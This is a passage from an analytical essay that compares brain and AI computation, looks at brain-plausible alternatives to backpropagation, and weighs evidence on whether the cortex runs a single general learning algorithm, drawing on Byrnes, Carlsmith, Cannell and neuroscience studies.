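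Byrnes makes the same comparison with GPT-3. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex does what GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that part would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He puts one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the cortex would use ten times as much computation per thought as GPT-3. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, the pass takes about 10¹² FLOP, and the cortex would use only three times as much.

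Processing one token probably isn't equivalent to a thought, but the comparison suggests that, on Byrnes's own figures, the brain isn't obviously better than a language model at using what it already knows. If the brain has a large advantage in computation, it must come mainly from how it learns.

### The computation in a lifetime

A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. With Carlsmith's middle figure, the brain's total computation over that time is

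10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computation.

| Brain's FLOP per second | Where the figure comes from | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | GPT-4's training ÷ lifetime | Grok 4's training ÷ lifetime |
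|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper bound | 10²³ | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's middle figure | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's range | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1.8 × 10²¹ | A seven-layer network for every neuron | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

Across Carlsmith's whole range, a human lifetime takes less computation than Grok 4's training. This supports the premise without relying on any comparison of data. But Grok 4's training could have taken anywhere from five to 50,000 times as much computation as a lifetime, and at the high end of Carlsmith's range, GPT-4's training took less than a lifetime does.

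The two amounts of computation also produced different abilities. GPT-4 can discuss more subjects, in more languages, than any person, but a person can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, look after a child and run a project for years. Training a model to know only what one adult knows might take much less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that much was clearly not enough to train one that can do everything an adult can do. We can't say which of these differences would change the ratio more, so a ratio of 20 doesn't mean that the brain needs a twentieth of the compute to reach the same performance.

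The totals also cover different activities. A brain's FLOP include all the seeing, moving and talking that a person does in 32 years, while a model's training total leaves out its later use. The person's total would be smaller if it counted only learning, and much larger if it included the evolutionary search that produced the brain's design.

The lifetime total also lets us estimate how much computation the brain does on each piece of data. Suppose GPT-4 trained on 15 trillion tokens, as several open models did, and that a person hears and reads 200 million. The person then uses 75,000 times less language. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the brain's total computation is only 20 times lower than GPT-4's, so it does about 3,750 times as much per token. The comparison is rough because much of that computation goes to sights, sounds and movement. But if the estimate is right, the brain does far more computation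 on each observation and still uses less in total, because it learns from so much less data. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, it would do 375,000 times as much computation per token, and its total would be higher than GPT-4's.

### Do Byrnes's hardware claims agree?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes claims that one consumer gaming GPU would be roughly enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He says training would take 1,000 times less computation than language models used in 2022. His example is GPT-4, so that would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He thinks it would take perhaps a couple of weeks to get from random settings to the level of an adult.

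Byrnes adds in a footnote that a single gaming GPU might take many months, and that he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, so his estimate of weeks doesn't apply to a single gaming GPU. The table gives the times for three totals of computation, assuming every chip runs at its peak speed. The gaming GPU is the Nvidia RTX 4090, which Byrnes says can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. A commenter on his 2023 post says it can reach up to 10¹⁵ with low-precision arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ at 16 bits of precision, and about twice that at eight.

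| Total training computation | One RTX 4090, Byrnes's speed | One RTX 4090, commenter's top speed | Ten H100s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second: 6.3 × 10²² | 24 years | 2 years | 73 days |
| A thousandth of GPT-4: 2 × 10²² | 7.6 years | 7.6 months | 23 days |
| 20 years at 10¹² FLOP per second: 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 3 months | 1 week | 18 hours |

For a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, Byrnes's claims agree fairly well if the chips run at their top low-precision speeds. The learning would then take many months on the gaming GPU and about 12 days on the H100s. At the speed Byrnes gives for the gaming GPU, "many months" becomes more than seven years. The claims also agree if his extra factor of 100 is right, as in the bottom row, but then "1,000 times less" would be a large understatement. At his upper bound of 10¹⁴, ten H100s would take over two months. His claims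 are therefore consistent only if the brain does less computation than his upper bound or the chips perform close to their theoretical best.

A couple of weeks is also about 500 times faster than 20 years of growing up. Byrnes expects to gain at least a factor of 100 by running the algorithm faster, letting many copies learn from different experiences at once, and dropping human inefficiencies. Researchers would have to supply those experiences at the same speed and merge what the copies learn. The copies can read and explore simulated worlds quickly, but they can't speed up real experiments or conversations with people.

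Byrnes is less certain than the short claims suggest. In 2023, he gave a 75 per cent chance that, three years after the method became widely known, one RTX 4090 could run an AI able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. That forecast was about running a finished system. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects early versions of any brain-like method to need perhaps 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. Using the middle estimate of the brain's computation, this would be 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as was used to train Grok 4. An estimate of the brain's computation is better evidence of what such a method could eventually need than of what its first working version would need.

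### Whether the brain would fit in memory

A chip needs to store the learned parameters and fetch them fast enough, as well as do arithmetic on them. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses took up one byte, they would need 100 terabytes of memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so it would take more than 4,000 of these cards just to store the parameters.

Byrnes replies that an adult brain stores far less than its synapses could hold. He first guessed about 10 gigabytes, the amount someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. In 2024, he raised this to at most about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised about 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusions, but 100 gigabytes would no longer fit on the gaming GPU.

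The commenter who disputed the chip's speed also objected that a fast circuit is not the same as a compact one. The brain has few of the connections it could have, and most are silent at any moment. A GPU reaches its top speed only on dense tables of numbers, where nearly every entry is nonzero. According to the commenter, running the brain's circuit as dense tables would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, because most of the arithmetic would involve zeros. Processing only the connections that matter avoids this, but then the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. It can fetch about 10¹² bytes per second, so 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, at one byte each, would require 100 such GPUs.

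Byrnes answers that an AI would work with the compressed knowledge and leave most of it unused at any moment, just as people can need a reminder to recall something they know. If that knowledge took up 10 gigabytes, the GPU could read all of it 100 times a second. This is a good answer for a finished system that mostly uses what it already knows.

It is less convincing for training. In the same 2024 update, Byrnes accepted that a learner may need much more capacity than its final knowledge requires, because it has to keep track of a vast number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case the evidence later favours one. The experiments with ensembles on 200 million tokens fit this, because eight networks found a good solution and one small network could then hold most of it. Byrnes guesses that fewer than one per cent of spikes involve such tracking. That would reduce the traffic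 to memory, but the learner would still have to store all the possibilities.

If many copies train at once on different experiences, the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for all of them, so the speed of memory matters less. The amount of memory still matters. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes discusses in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs for this reason. That is a small cluster by the standards of today's AI companies, but much more hardware than a gaming PC.

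### What 20 watts tells us

Energy use depends on both the number of operations and the energy per operation, which is a property of the hardware. The brain could therefore run on about 20 watts without having a superior algorithm, though people sometimes cite that figure as proof of one.

A brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours over 10⁹ seconds. Suppose it performs the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. H100s drawing 700 watts each and running at 40 per cent of peak speed would use about 490,000 kilowatt-hours to do the same computation, nearly 90 times as much. The algorithm can't explain this difference, because the number of FLOP is assumed to be the same in both cases. If the brain instead performs 10¹³ FLOP per second, rather than the 10¹⁵ assumed here, the chips would need a hundredth as much energy, slightly less than the brain uses.

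Part of the brain's advantage is that its synapses store and process information in the same place, while a GPU constantly moves numbers between memory and processor. But the brain also wastes energy. Byrnes points out that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike, without computing anything.

Physics limits how much computation the brain can do. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, and Carlsmith cites a calculation that 20 watts could power at most about 2 × 10²² bit erasures per second. A single FLOP involves many erasures. This limit helps rule out the most extreme estimates, such as those for simulating every molecule, but it doesn't rule out any of Carlsmith's range.

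Energy is also a minor expense. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which Byrnes estimates would cost about $2 an hour. Many employers would pay that for a human-level worker.

### Why backpropagation looks strange in a brain

Even if the brain does little computation in total, its way of adjusting synapses may be no better than the one AI already uses. In gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, backpropagation works out the changes to the parameters. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers:

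error of neuron j = slope of j × sum over k of (w_jk × error of k)

Each neuron k receives signals from j, w_jk is the strength of the connection from j to k, and the slope measures how strongly j responds to a small change in its input. The program then changes the strength of each connection leading into j in proportion to both j's error and the activity of the neuron at the other end.

A computer can easily send errors backward through the same connections that carry signals forward, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction. To send errors back, the brain would seem to need a second set of connections with matching strengths. It would also have to keep the errors separate from ordinary signals and remember what each neuron was doing until its error arrived. The biologist Francis Crick made objections of this kind famous in 1989.

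In predictive coding, each layer of the network predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and separate neurons represent the prediction errors. During training, the input and the correct output stay fixed while the activity in between shifts until the total squared error reaches a minimum. This settling spreads the output error back through the network. Each synapse then changes according to the activity on one side of it and the error on the other, so it needs only local information.

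Equilibrium propagation does without error neurons. A network with two-way connections settles into a stable state, its answer. A small force, β, then nudges the output towards the right answer, and the network settles again. With s for a neuron's activity, the connection between neurons i and j changes in proportion to

(s_i × s_j after the nudge − s_i × s_j before it) ÷ β

If two neurons have activities of 0.50 and 0.60 before the nudge and 0.52 and 0.66 after it, the product of their activities rises from 0.300 to 0.343, and the connection between them becomes stronger. For a very small nudge, these changes match the gradient that backpropagation would compute.

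### How the alternatives perform

Both methods work on small problems. In a 2024 benchmark, Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding could match backpropagation on fairly shallow image networks but fell behind on deeper ones. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues found a way to train networks of up to 128 layers with predictive coding, though only on simple classification tasks. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, also from 2025, describes a 13-layer network that reached 93.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A comparable network trained with backpropagation does about as well.

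This is good progress on depth, but it is far from training language models on trillions of tokens. Comparing accuracy with backpropagation also leaves out the computation needed for settling. If a network needs 20 rounds to settle, and each round takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, learning from each example takes about 20 times the FLOP. Special hardware could use much less energy by letting the network settle physically, as a stretched spring does. On GPUs, the extra rounds add computation without any benefit unless the method also learns more from each example.

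### O'Reilly's account of the cortex

The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly thinks that the cortex has its own way of approximating backpropagation. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he argues that any theory of cortical learning must use an algorithm known to work at scale, run on circuits that the cortex has, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. He thinks backpropagation is the only learning method that meets the first requirement, writing that "nothing else even comes close".

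In his theory, the cortex repeats a cycle about five times a second. It first predicts what will happen next, and its activity reflects that prediction. Then the outcome arrives through strong connections into the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, and activity across the network shifts to reflect what happened. The difference between the two patterns of activity is the error, so no neuron has to represent it separately. Two-way connections carry the shift to earlier layers, much as they carry the nudge in equilibrium propagation.

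Each synapse then has to detect whether activity rose or fell between prediction and outcome. O'Reilly proposes that it does this through two competing enzymes. One strengthens the synapse and responds quickly, so it mostly reflects the outcome. The other weakens the synapse and responds slowly, so it still reflects the prediction.

He cites an experiment on living brain tissue in a dish. The researchers stimulated pairs of connected neurons for 200 milliseconds at a time. The connection grew stronger when the rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses per second halfway through, weakened when the rate fell from 50 to 25, and didn't change overall when the rate stayed at 25 or 50. These results fit the theory and count against the older idea that synapses simply strengthen when the neurons on both sides are very active, since constant stimulation at 50 involved the most activity.

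The result is striking, but it comes from a handful of stimulation patterns in a dish and didn't directly test the proposed speeds of the two enzymes. O'Reilly has also implemented the theory in large simulations of spiking neurons. These learn a range of psychological tasks but don't yet show that the theory scales as backpropagation does. By Byrnes's standard, a complete and correct theory would produce a simulation with all the abilities of the cortex. That standard is a bit harsh, because backpropagation looked unimpressive for decades before it had enough data and hardware.

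If O'Reilly is right, the brain's learning rule would make approximately the same changes to connection strengths as backpropagation, but take more steps on a chip. Any advantage in data efficiency would have to come from something else, such as what the cortex tries to predict, how its regions connect, or what the rest of the brain rewards.

### Hinton's suggestion

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make backpropagation popular in the 1980s, spent years looking for the algorithm the brain uses instead. In 2022, he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on deliberately wrong data. He reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised a little less well on several of his small test problems.

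In interviews the following year, he suggested that backpropagation may be the better algorithm. He reasoned that GPT-4 contains far more knowledge than any one person has, although it probably has about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Backpropagation therefore seems to be very good at storing a lot of knowledge in a limited number of parameters.

But Hinton's comparison measures knowledge per connection, and GPT-4 also saw tens of thousands of times more text than a person does. A brain has an enormous number of connections and only a few decades of experience to train them. Its learning rule could store less knowledge per connection than backpropagation does and still be better at learning from a few examples. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that the brain's rule is better in general, but it doesn't show which rule would need less computation to reach the same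 skill from the same data. To find out, researchers would have to train networks of equal size with each rule on the same small dataset and count all the FLOP, including those used for settling.

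## Whether the cortex runs one general learning algorithm

The main evidence that the brain's learning algorithm is simple enough to find comes from the cerebral cortex, which handles vision, speech, movement and planning with tissue that looks much the same everywhere. People who cite this evidence often run four claims together:

1. Cortical tissue has roughly the same structure everywhere.
2. All parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm. This is the hypothesis of cortical uniformity.
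3. The cortex learns from scratch, meaning that it starts out useless and becomes useful only by learning within a lifetime.
4. This algorithm is what makes people intelligent.

Each claim could be true without the next. Two identical memory chips can hold different programs, and similar tissue could likewise run different algorithms. A single algorithm could start from settings that evolution had already tuned, as a pretrained network does when it is trained on a new task. And an animal's cortex could learn everything from scratch while some other part of the brain supplied most of the animal's intelligence.

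### Mountcastle's proposal

The first two claims go back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s, he recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and found that neurons on a vertical line through all the layers tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus. He called such a group a column. Neuroscientists later found columns in other regions, and Mountcastle came to regard the column as the basic unit of the whole cortex, as *The life of the cortical column* recounts.

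In 1978, Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every region of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, processes information in a similar way. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*. On this view, a region becomes motor or visual because of what it connects to, so working out the local circuit in one region would reveal a great deal about the others. Mountcastle distinguished this from the older idea of equipotentiality, that one part of the cortex can stand in for another. He thought the regions do different jobs and that genes specify the connections between them.

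Jeff Hawkins popularized the proposal in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Alex Zhu (2020), in *How uniform is the neocortex?*, quotes Hawkins's summary that the regions look the same, so perhaps they perform the same basic operation. This is a reasonable guess, but the memory chips show why we can't tell from appearance alone whether it is right.

### How alike the tissue is

Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, reviewed how cortical neurons connect, mostly in rodents. Many regions have the same three main classes of excitatory neurons (cells that make other cells more likely to fire), and similar rules for which class connects to which. Signals from the senses arrive through the thalamus, many of them in layer 4. Layer 4 cells pass them to cells that link cortical regions, and these drive large cells in layer 5, which send signals to the brainstem and spinal cord. This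 is the main route, but every class also receives signals from outside the local circuit.

Cortical neurons connect very selectively. A cubic millimetre of rodent cortex has about 100,000 neurons, which could form 10 billion links, but it contains only about a billion synapses. By one estimate, more than half of those synapses come from neurons elsewhere, and a connected pair typically shares four or five synapses. So only about one in a hundred possible links exists, and the existing links follow similar rules in different regions.

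Harris and Shepherd compare cortical regions to hands and feet, which have the same kinds of bones in the same order but in different proportions. The number of cells is also similar across regions, though not equal everywhere. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, reported the same number of neurons under a square millimetre of surface in five regions and five species, even where the cortex was thicker. After three decades of dispute, Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the count with modern methods and got the same result. But *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* describes a steady change in both density and number across the primate cortex.

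The largest known differences in local wiring are in layer 4. In a cat's visual cortex, layer 4 cells already respond to edges at a particular angle, while in tree shrews cells first do so at the next stage, in layers 2 and 3. In rodents' touch and hearing regions, inhibition arrives slightly after excitation, which gives each cell a brief moment to fire and makes it sensitive to timing. Primary visual cortex in primates has extra sublayers. A defender of uniformity in the forum discussion *How homogeneous is the neocortex?* replies that other mammals see without those sublayers, so they are probably refinements of a shared design. Cadwell and colleagues (2019) note in *Development and Arealization of the Cerebral Cortex* that researchers have found neurons with typical layer 4 connections in motor cortex, which was once thought to lack that layer.

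Newer surveys of cell types show a similar pattern. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared gene activity in individual cells from eight regions of the adult human cortex. All eight had the same broad types of cells, in different proportions, and primary visual cortex had the most distinctive excitatory cells. Detailed wiring maps don't yet allow the same comparison. The MICrONS project's 2025 map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex covers only neighbouring visual areas, so it can't show whether distant regions are wired the same way.

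### The trouble with columns

Mountcastle's basic unit has held up less well than his general idea. Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed 50 years of research and concluded that the column may have no function, partly because of evidence from squirrel monkeys. In many primates, the primary visual cortex has bands of cells that respond mainly to one eye. *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* summarises earlier reports that some squirrel monkeys have these bands and others have none, although cells in a squirrel monkey's visual cortex seem able to detect depth by comparing input from the two eyes.

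Comparisons between species have since become less clear. Researchers long believed that rodents had no such bands, according to *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*, but *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* reports something similar in mice. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026), the philosopher Philipp Haueis and the neuroscientist Daniel Margulies discuss whether to abandon the concept. They say its central purpose was to identify a building block that performs the same computation everywhere, and that scientists should retire a concept that persistently fails at its central purpose.

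This weakens the first claim more than the second, because the cortex could use the same learning rule everywhere without dividing into separate modules. The bands could be a side effect of how nerve fibres grow.

### One algorithm with different settings

When a mouse runs, many cells in the upper layers of its visual cortex respond more strongly to what it sees, while similar cells in its auditory cortex respond less to what it hears. The wiring seems to be the same in both places. Harris and Shepherd suggest that the effects differ because particular connections differ in strength, just as the same electronic circuit can amplify or weaken a signal depending on the values of its components.

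This is good support for the standard reply to the objection that cortical regions differ, which is that one algorithm can run with different settings. Steven Byrnes makes the same reply in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. In machine learning, developers can change a network's learning rate, its objective and the connections between its parts without changing its basic learning algorithm, and Byrnes thinks most differences between cortical regions are of this kind.

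He points out that the six-layered cortex shades gradually into the simpler three-layered cortex, with working tissue at every stage in between. Two versions of one learning algorithm could be connected by a similar series of useful programs, unlike two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles. The argument is clever, but it shows only that the tissue changes smoothly, which neighbouring tissue might do for developmental reasons, whatever it computes.

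The reply about settings could also make uniformity impossible to disprove, if any difference counts as a setting. Byrnes avoids this problem by predicting that a researcher who understood one region in detail would be well on the way to understanding all the others. Nobody understands any region well enough yet to test this.

We can't rely on expert opinion instead, because we hardly know what experts think. *Survey on cortical uniformity* contacted 135 neuroscientists and received six answers.

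### How genes divide the cortex before birth

*Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* describes two classic accounts of how cortical regions become different. In the protomap hypothesis, chemical gradients in the embryo mark cells for their future regions before signals arrive from the senses. In the protocortex hypothesis, the cortex starts out uniform, and nerve fibres from the thalamus later give each region its identity.

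Both are partly right. In 2001, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of a growth factor to the back of the cortex in mouse embryos, and a partial second map of the whiskers formed. So genes and chemical signals do a lot to lay out the cortex's regions. But layer 4 also depends on input. According to Harris and Shepherd, the whisker area of a mouse's cortex adapts if the mouse has an unusual number of whiskers, and cells need signals from the thalamus to develop some of layer 4's typical features. *Bilateral enucleation alters gene expression and intraneocortical connections in the mouse* describes a consensus that genes and sensory activity work together.

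The same seems to be true of people. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* reports that in the second trimester, cells at the front and back of the human cortex already differ in which genes they use. But the cells that will produce neurons show little sign of the many regions that will form. *New insights into the development of the human cerebral cortex* adds that regional differences in gene activity are clearer early in fetal life than around birth. Cadwell and colleagues propose that genes first mark out broad regions and that neural activity then sharpens the boundaries.

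All of this is consistent with Mountcastle's view, since he already expected genes to specify the connections. It is also consistent with learning from scratch, because a region can inherit its place in the network and its settings without inheriting any knowledge. To refute learning from scratch, researchers would have to find a cortical circuit that does something useful for the animal before the circuit has had a chance to learn.

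### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

The most famous evidence for uniformity comes from newborn ferrets, which are convenient to study because their visual pathways are still immature. Mriganka Sur and colleagues destroyed some of the usual targets of the optic nerve and cut the auditory part of the thalamus off from the ears. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

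In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur examined this rewired cortex. Its cells responded to edges at particular angles about as selectively as cells in normal visual cortex. Cells that responded to similar angles were grouped together, as in visual cortex, but less neatly. The sideways connections between cells were longer and patchier than in normal auditory cortex, but less so than in visual cortex.

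Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested what the animals could see. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go one way for a light and the other way for a sound, using lights that the ferrets could see with the normal side. Then they presented lights that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets treated these as lights, not as sounds. They could also tell coarser stripes from finer ones with the rewired pathway, although they couldn't see stripes as fine as they could with the normal one.

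These results show that the signals a region receives during development greatly influence what it becomes. In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell attributes the poorer vision to crude surgery. He may be right, or auditory cortex may inherit some features that make it worse at vision. The intermediate connections fit either explanation.

The experiment has two other limits. It compares two sensory regions that both normally receive organised maps from the thalamus, so it provides little evidence about regions for planning or language. The cortex might also inherit several programs, with its input determining which one runs. Zhu compares this to stem cells, which start out much alike and specialise according to their surroundings. Visual signals might activate a visual program wherever they arrive, which would explain the ferret results without a general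 learning algorithm.

### Visual cortex in blind people

Reading Braille is a better test of the idea of inherited programs, because people invented Braille too recently for evolution to have produced a program for it. In people who have been blind from an early age, reading Braille activates the visual cortex. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex caused early-blind people to misread Braille, but similar pulses didn't disturb sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. This showed that the activity in blind readers contributes to their reading. In 2000, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman blind from birth who lost her ability to read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex, although she could still feel the dots.

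Some blind people also find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011, Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of two such people and found that their visual cortex responded more to recordings with echoes than to similar recordings without them. Cannell considers this strong evidence that the brain can reorganise itself to solve entirely new problems.

Other neuroscientists doubt that such regions learn new functions at all. In 2023, Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed famous examples of reorganisation and argued that the brain mostly makes more use of abilities a region already has. A 2008 study by Lotfi Merabet and colleagues supports this. Sighted people wore blindfolds for five days, and their visual cortex began to respond to touch. The responses disappeared within a day after the blindfolds came off. Such quick changes suggest that the connections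 carrying touch signals already existed.

If that is right, the visual cortex may be good at analysing the shapes of Braille letters and the layout of a room because these are spatial problems, like seeing. This is still evidence that one piece of cortex can work with data from several senses, but weaker evidence that any piece can learn anything.

### Recovery after early damage

Some children recover well after losing a large part of the cortex. Zhu mentions a man who lost the left half of his brain at five but grew up to have above-average intelligence, graduate from college and hold a steady job. The left half normally controls most language production, so the right half must have taken over that function.

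But the right half has its own counterparts to the language regions on the left, so one half of the brain can replace the other even if not every region can do every job. Most people who lose half of the cortex never regain half of their field of view or the full use of one hand. These losses are due as much to the missing connections to the eyes and muscles as to the missing cortex.

A case that Martha Farah and colleagues described in 2000 is harder to reconcile with uniformity. Meningitis had damaged regions towards the back of a boy's brain when he was one day old. At 16, he still could not recognise faces normally, though he was much better at recognising other objects. If all cortex could learn to recognise faces equally well, 16 years should have been enough for another region to take over.

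Cannell answered a commenter's general point about face blindness by saying that damage to hardware also destroys the software on it. This is a good answer for adults, who have already learned to recognise faces, but not for a boy who had barely seen a face before his illness. A defender of the single-algorithm view could say that he lost the only region with the right connections, since Mountcastle never claimed that all regions have the same ones. If so, a region's inherited connections have an important effect on what it can learn.

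### Byrnes on learning from scratch

Byrnes thinks that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, not just the cortex, learns from scratch. This includes the cortex and striatum (a set of structures beneath the cortex), which together make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum, at the back, which makes up another 10 per cent. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth, so he thinks they control whatever useful things a newborn does.

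Byrnes expects a cortex that learns from scratch to inherit its learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings, so he does not mean that it is a blank slate. He says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch, so the third claim could be true even if the second were completely false. He also does not mean that all learned behaviour comes from the environment. In his invented example, a bird inherits a sense of what a good song sounds like but has to learn by trial and error how to sing it.

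One line of evidence is that newborns seem to do little with the cortex. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a baby's eye, face, head and limb movements at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. Older babies are less useful for testing the hypothesis, because by three months a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn.

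More evidence comes from tiny neurons called granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many different ways before passing them on. Byrnes argues that which cell connects to which nearby fibre is probably random, partly because the genome is too small to specify so many connections. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion granule cells. In fruit flies, similar cells connect differently even in genetically identical animals. If the connections are random, the next group of cells can't use the signals it receives until it has learned what they mean. This argument is quite convincing for the cerebellum, but less so for the cortex, because only some cortical regions have granule cells in layer 4.

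Byrnes says he is confident mostly because he has spent years using the hypothesis to explain facts about the brain without reaching a dead end. That is hard for anyone else to check. He says that psychologists who believe in inborn mental modules, such as Steven Pinker, would strongly disagree with him, and that few neuroscientists have asked the question directly.

The third claim matters more than the second for the gap in data between people and machines. If the cortex starts out useless, evolution can't have pretrained it the way developers pretrain a language model, which weakens one explanation for the gap. But evolution could still reduce the data a learner needs by making a baby look at informative things. Newborns turn towards patterns that resemble faces, and Byrnes cites work attributing most of what newborns perceive and do to the older parts of the brain. Such a reflex could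 provide thousands of well-chosen examples to a cortex with no built-in knowledge of faces.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

Cannell draws a different conclusion from similar evidence. He calls the brain a universal learning machine and contrasts this view with the theory of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who see the mind as a collection of programs that each evolved for one problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. A universal learning machine has only three important inborn parts: a weak prior about the world, an initial standard for what counts as good or bad, and a general learning procedure. It builds everything else from experience.

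Cannell argues that the genome can hold a rule for almost every connection in an animal with 1,000 neurons, but has to encode the large regions of a bigger brain as a repeating pattern. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but he sees no reason to think it has a longer inherited description than a much smaller region.

A commenter objected that particular regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that many young mammals can do complicated things soon after birth. The commenter added that deep learning needs far more data than people do, which suggests that people have stronger priors. Cannell replied that small, short-lived animals have less time to learn and therefore rely more on inborn circuits. He said that rabbits can move about fairly well without a cortex, while large primates depend on it almost completely. If everyone inherits the same long-distance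 wiring, we would expect the regions to be in the same places.

Cannell and Byrnes both believe that the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, but only Byrnes concludes that AI is missing it. In his essay, Cannell took the success of deep learning as evidence that researchers already had the right kind of algorithm. He expected human-level AI to arrive around the time developers could train networks with about as many neurons and synapses as the brain, and he quoted with approval the economist Robin Hanson's view that new architectures would make only minor contributions.

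### The parts below the cortex

Even if the cortex runs one general algorithm, the decisive part of human intelligence could lie outside the cortex. Cannell gives a central role to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. He compares them to a computer's central processor, which controls the rest of the machine. On his account, they learn to switch connections between cortical regions on and off, so that one region's output reaches another only when a task requires it.

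With 100 cortical regions, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible routes from one region to another. A controller with one simple unit for each route, and every unit connected to every other, would need 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million connections. With 1,000 regions, it would need a trillion. Cannell therefore expects the real controller to have far fewer connections and to work from a compressed summary of what each region is doing. He says he doesn't know exactly which kind of switching the basal ganglia perform.

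If he is right about the basal ganglia, a system that copied only the cortex would recognise patterns well but would have no good way to combine them into a chain of thought. The design could still be simple, since the basal ganglia might also use one learning rule throughout.

The brain's inborn steering circuits are a bigger problem for the idea that a simple algorithm is enough. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how these circuits determine what the rest of the brain has to learn. They seem to consist of many specialised parts rather than a uniform sheet. If they are essential, the general algorithm might fit on a page while the rewards and reflexes that make it useful would take years to work out. Byrnes accepts that the steering circuits are important but thinks an AI would need only some of them.

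Birds also give us reason to doubt that general learning depends on the neocortex's six-layered structure. Crows make tools and solve difficult puzzles without a neocortex. According to Harris and Shepherd, birds do have cells that may correspond to those in layer 4. Birds and mammals may learn well because they share a pattern of connections, or each group may have evolved its own solution. If a good general learner evolved twice, engineers might find one more easily too.

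A brain structure can be large and built from a repeated circuit yet contribute little to general intelligence. The cerebellum has more than half of the brain's neurons, but Byrnes notes that people can live independently and hold a job without one.

### People and chimpanzees

Byrnes has another reason, besides the small size of the genome, to expect a simple core of intelligence even if the cortex isn't uniform. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, perhaps 300,000 generations. That left little time for thousands of new mental programs for mathematics and engineering to evolve, and people had no use for such programs until very recently.

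The genetic difference puts a rough limit on how much evolution could have changed. The two species differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, so about half of those changes happened on the human side. Each takes about 33 bits to write down, mostly to say where in the genome it is. The whole list of single-letter changes would therefore take up

17.5 million × 33 bits ≈ 5.8 × 10⁸ bits

or about 70 megabytes, and most of the changes probably have no effect. Larger insertions and deletions would add to this. The difference that made people able to do science must be small compared with the design of a brain, most of which chimpanzees have too.

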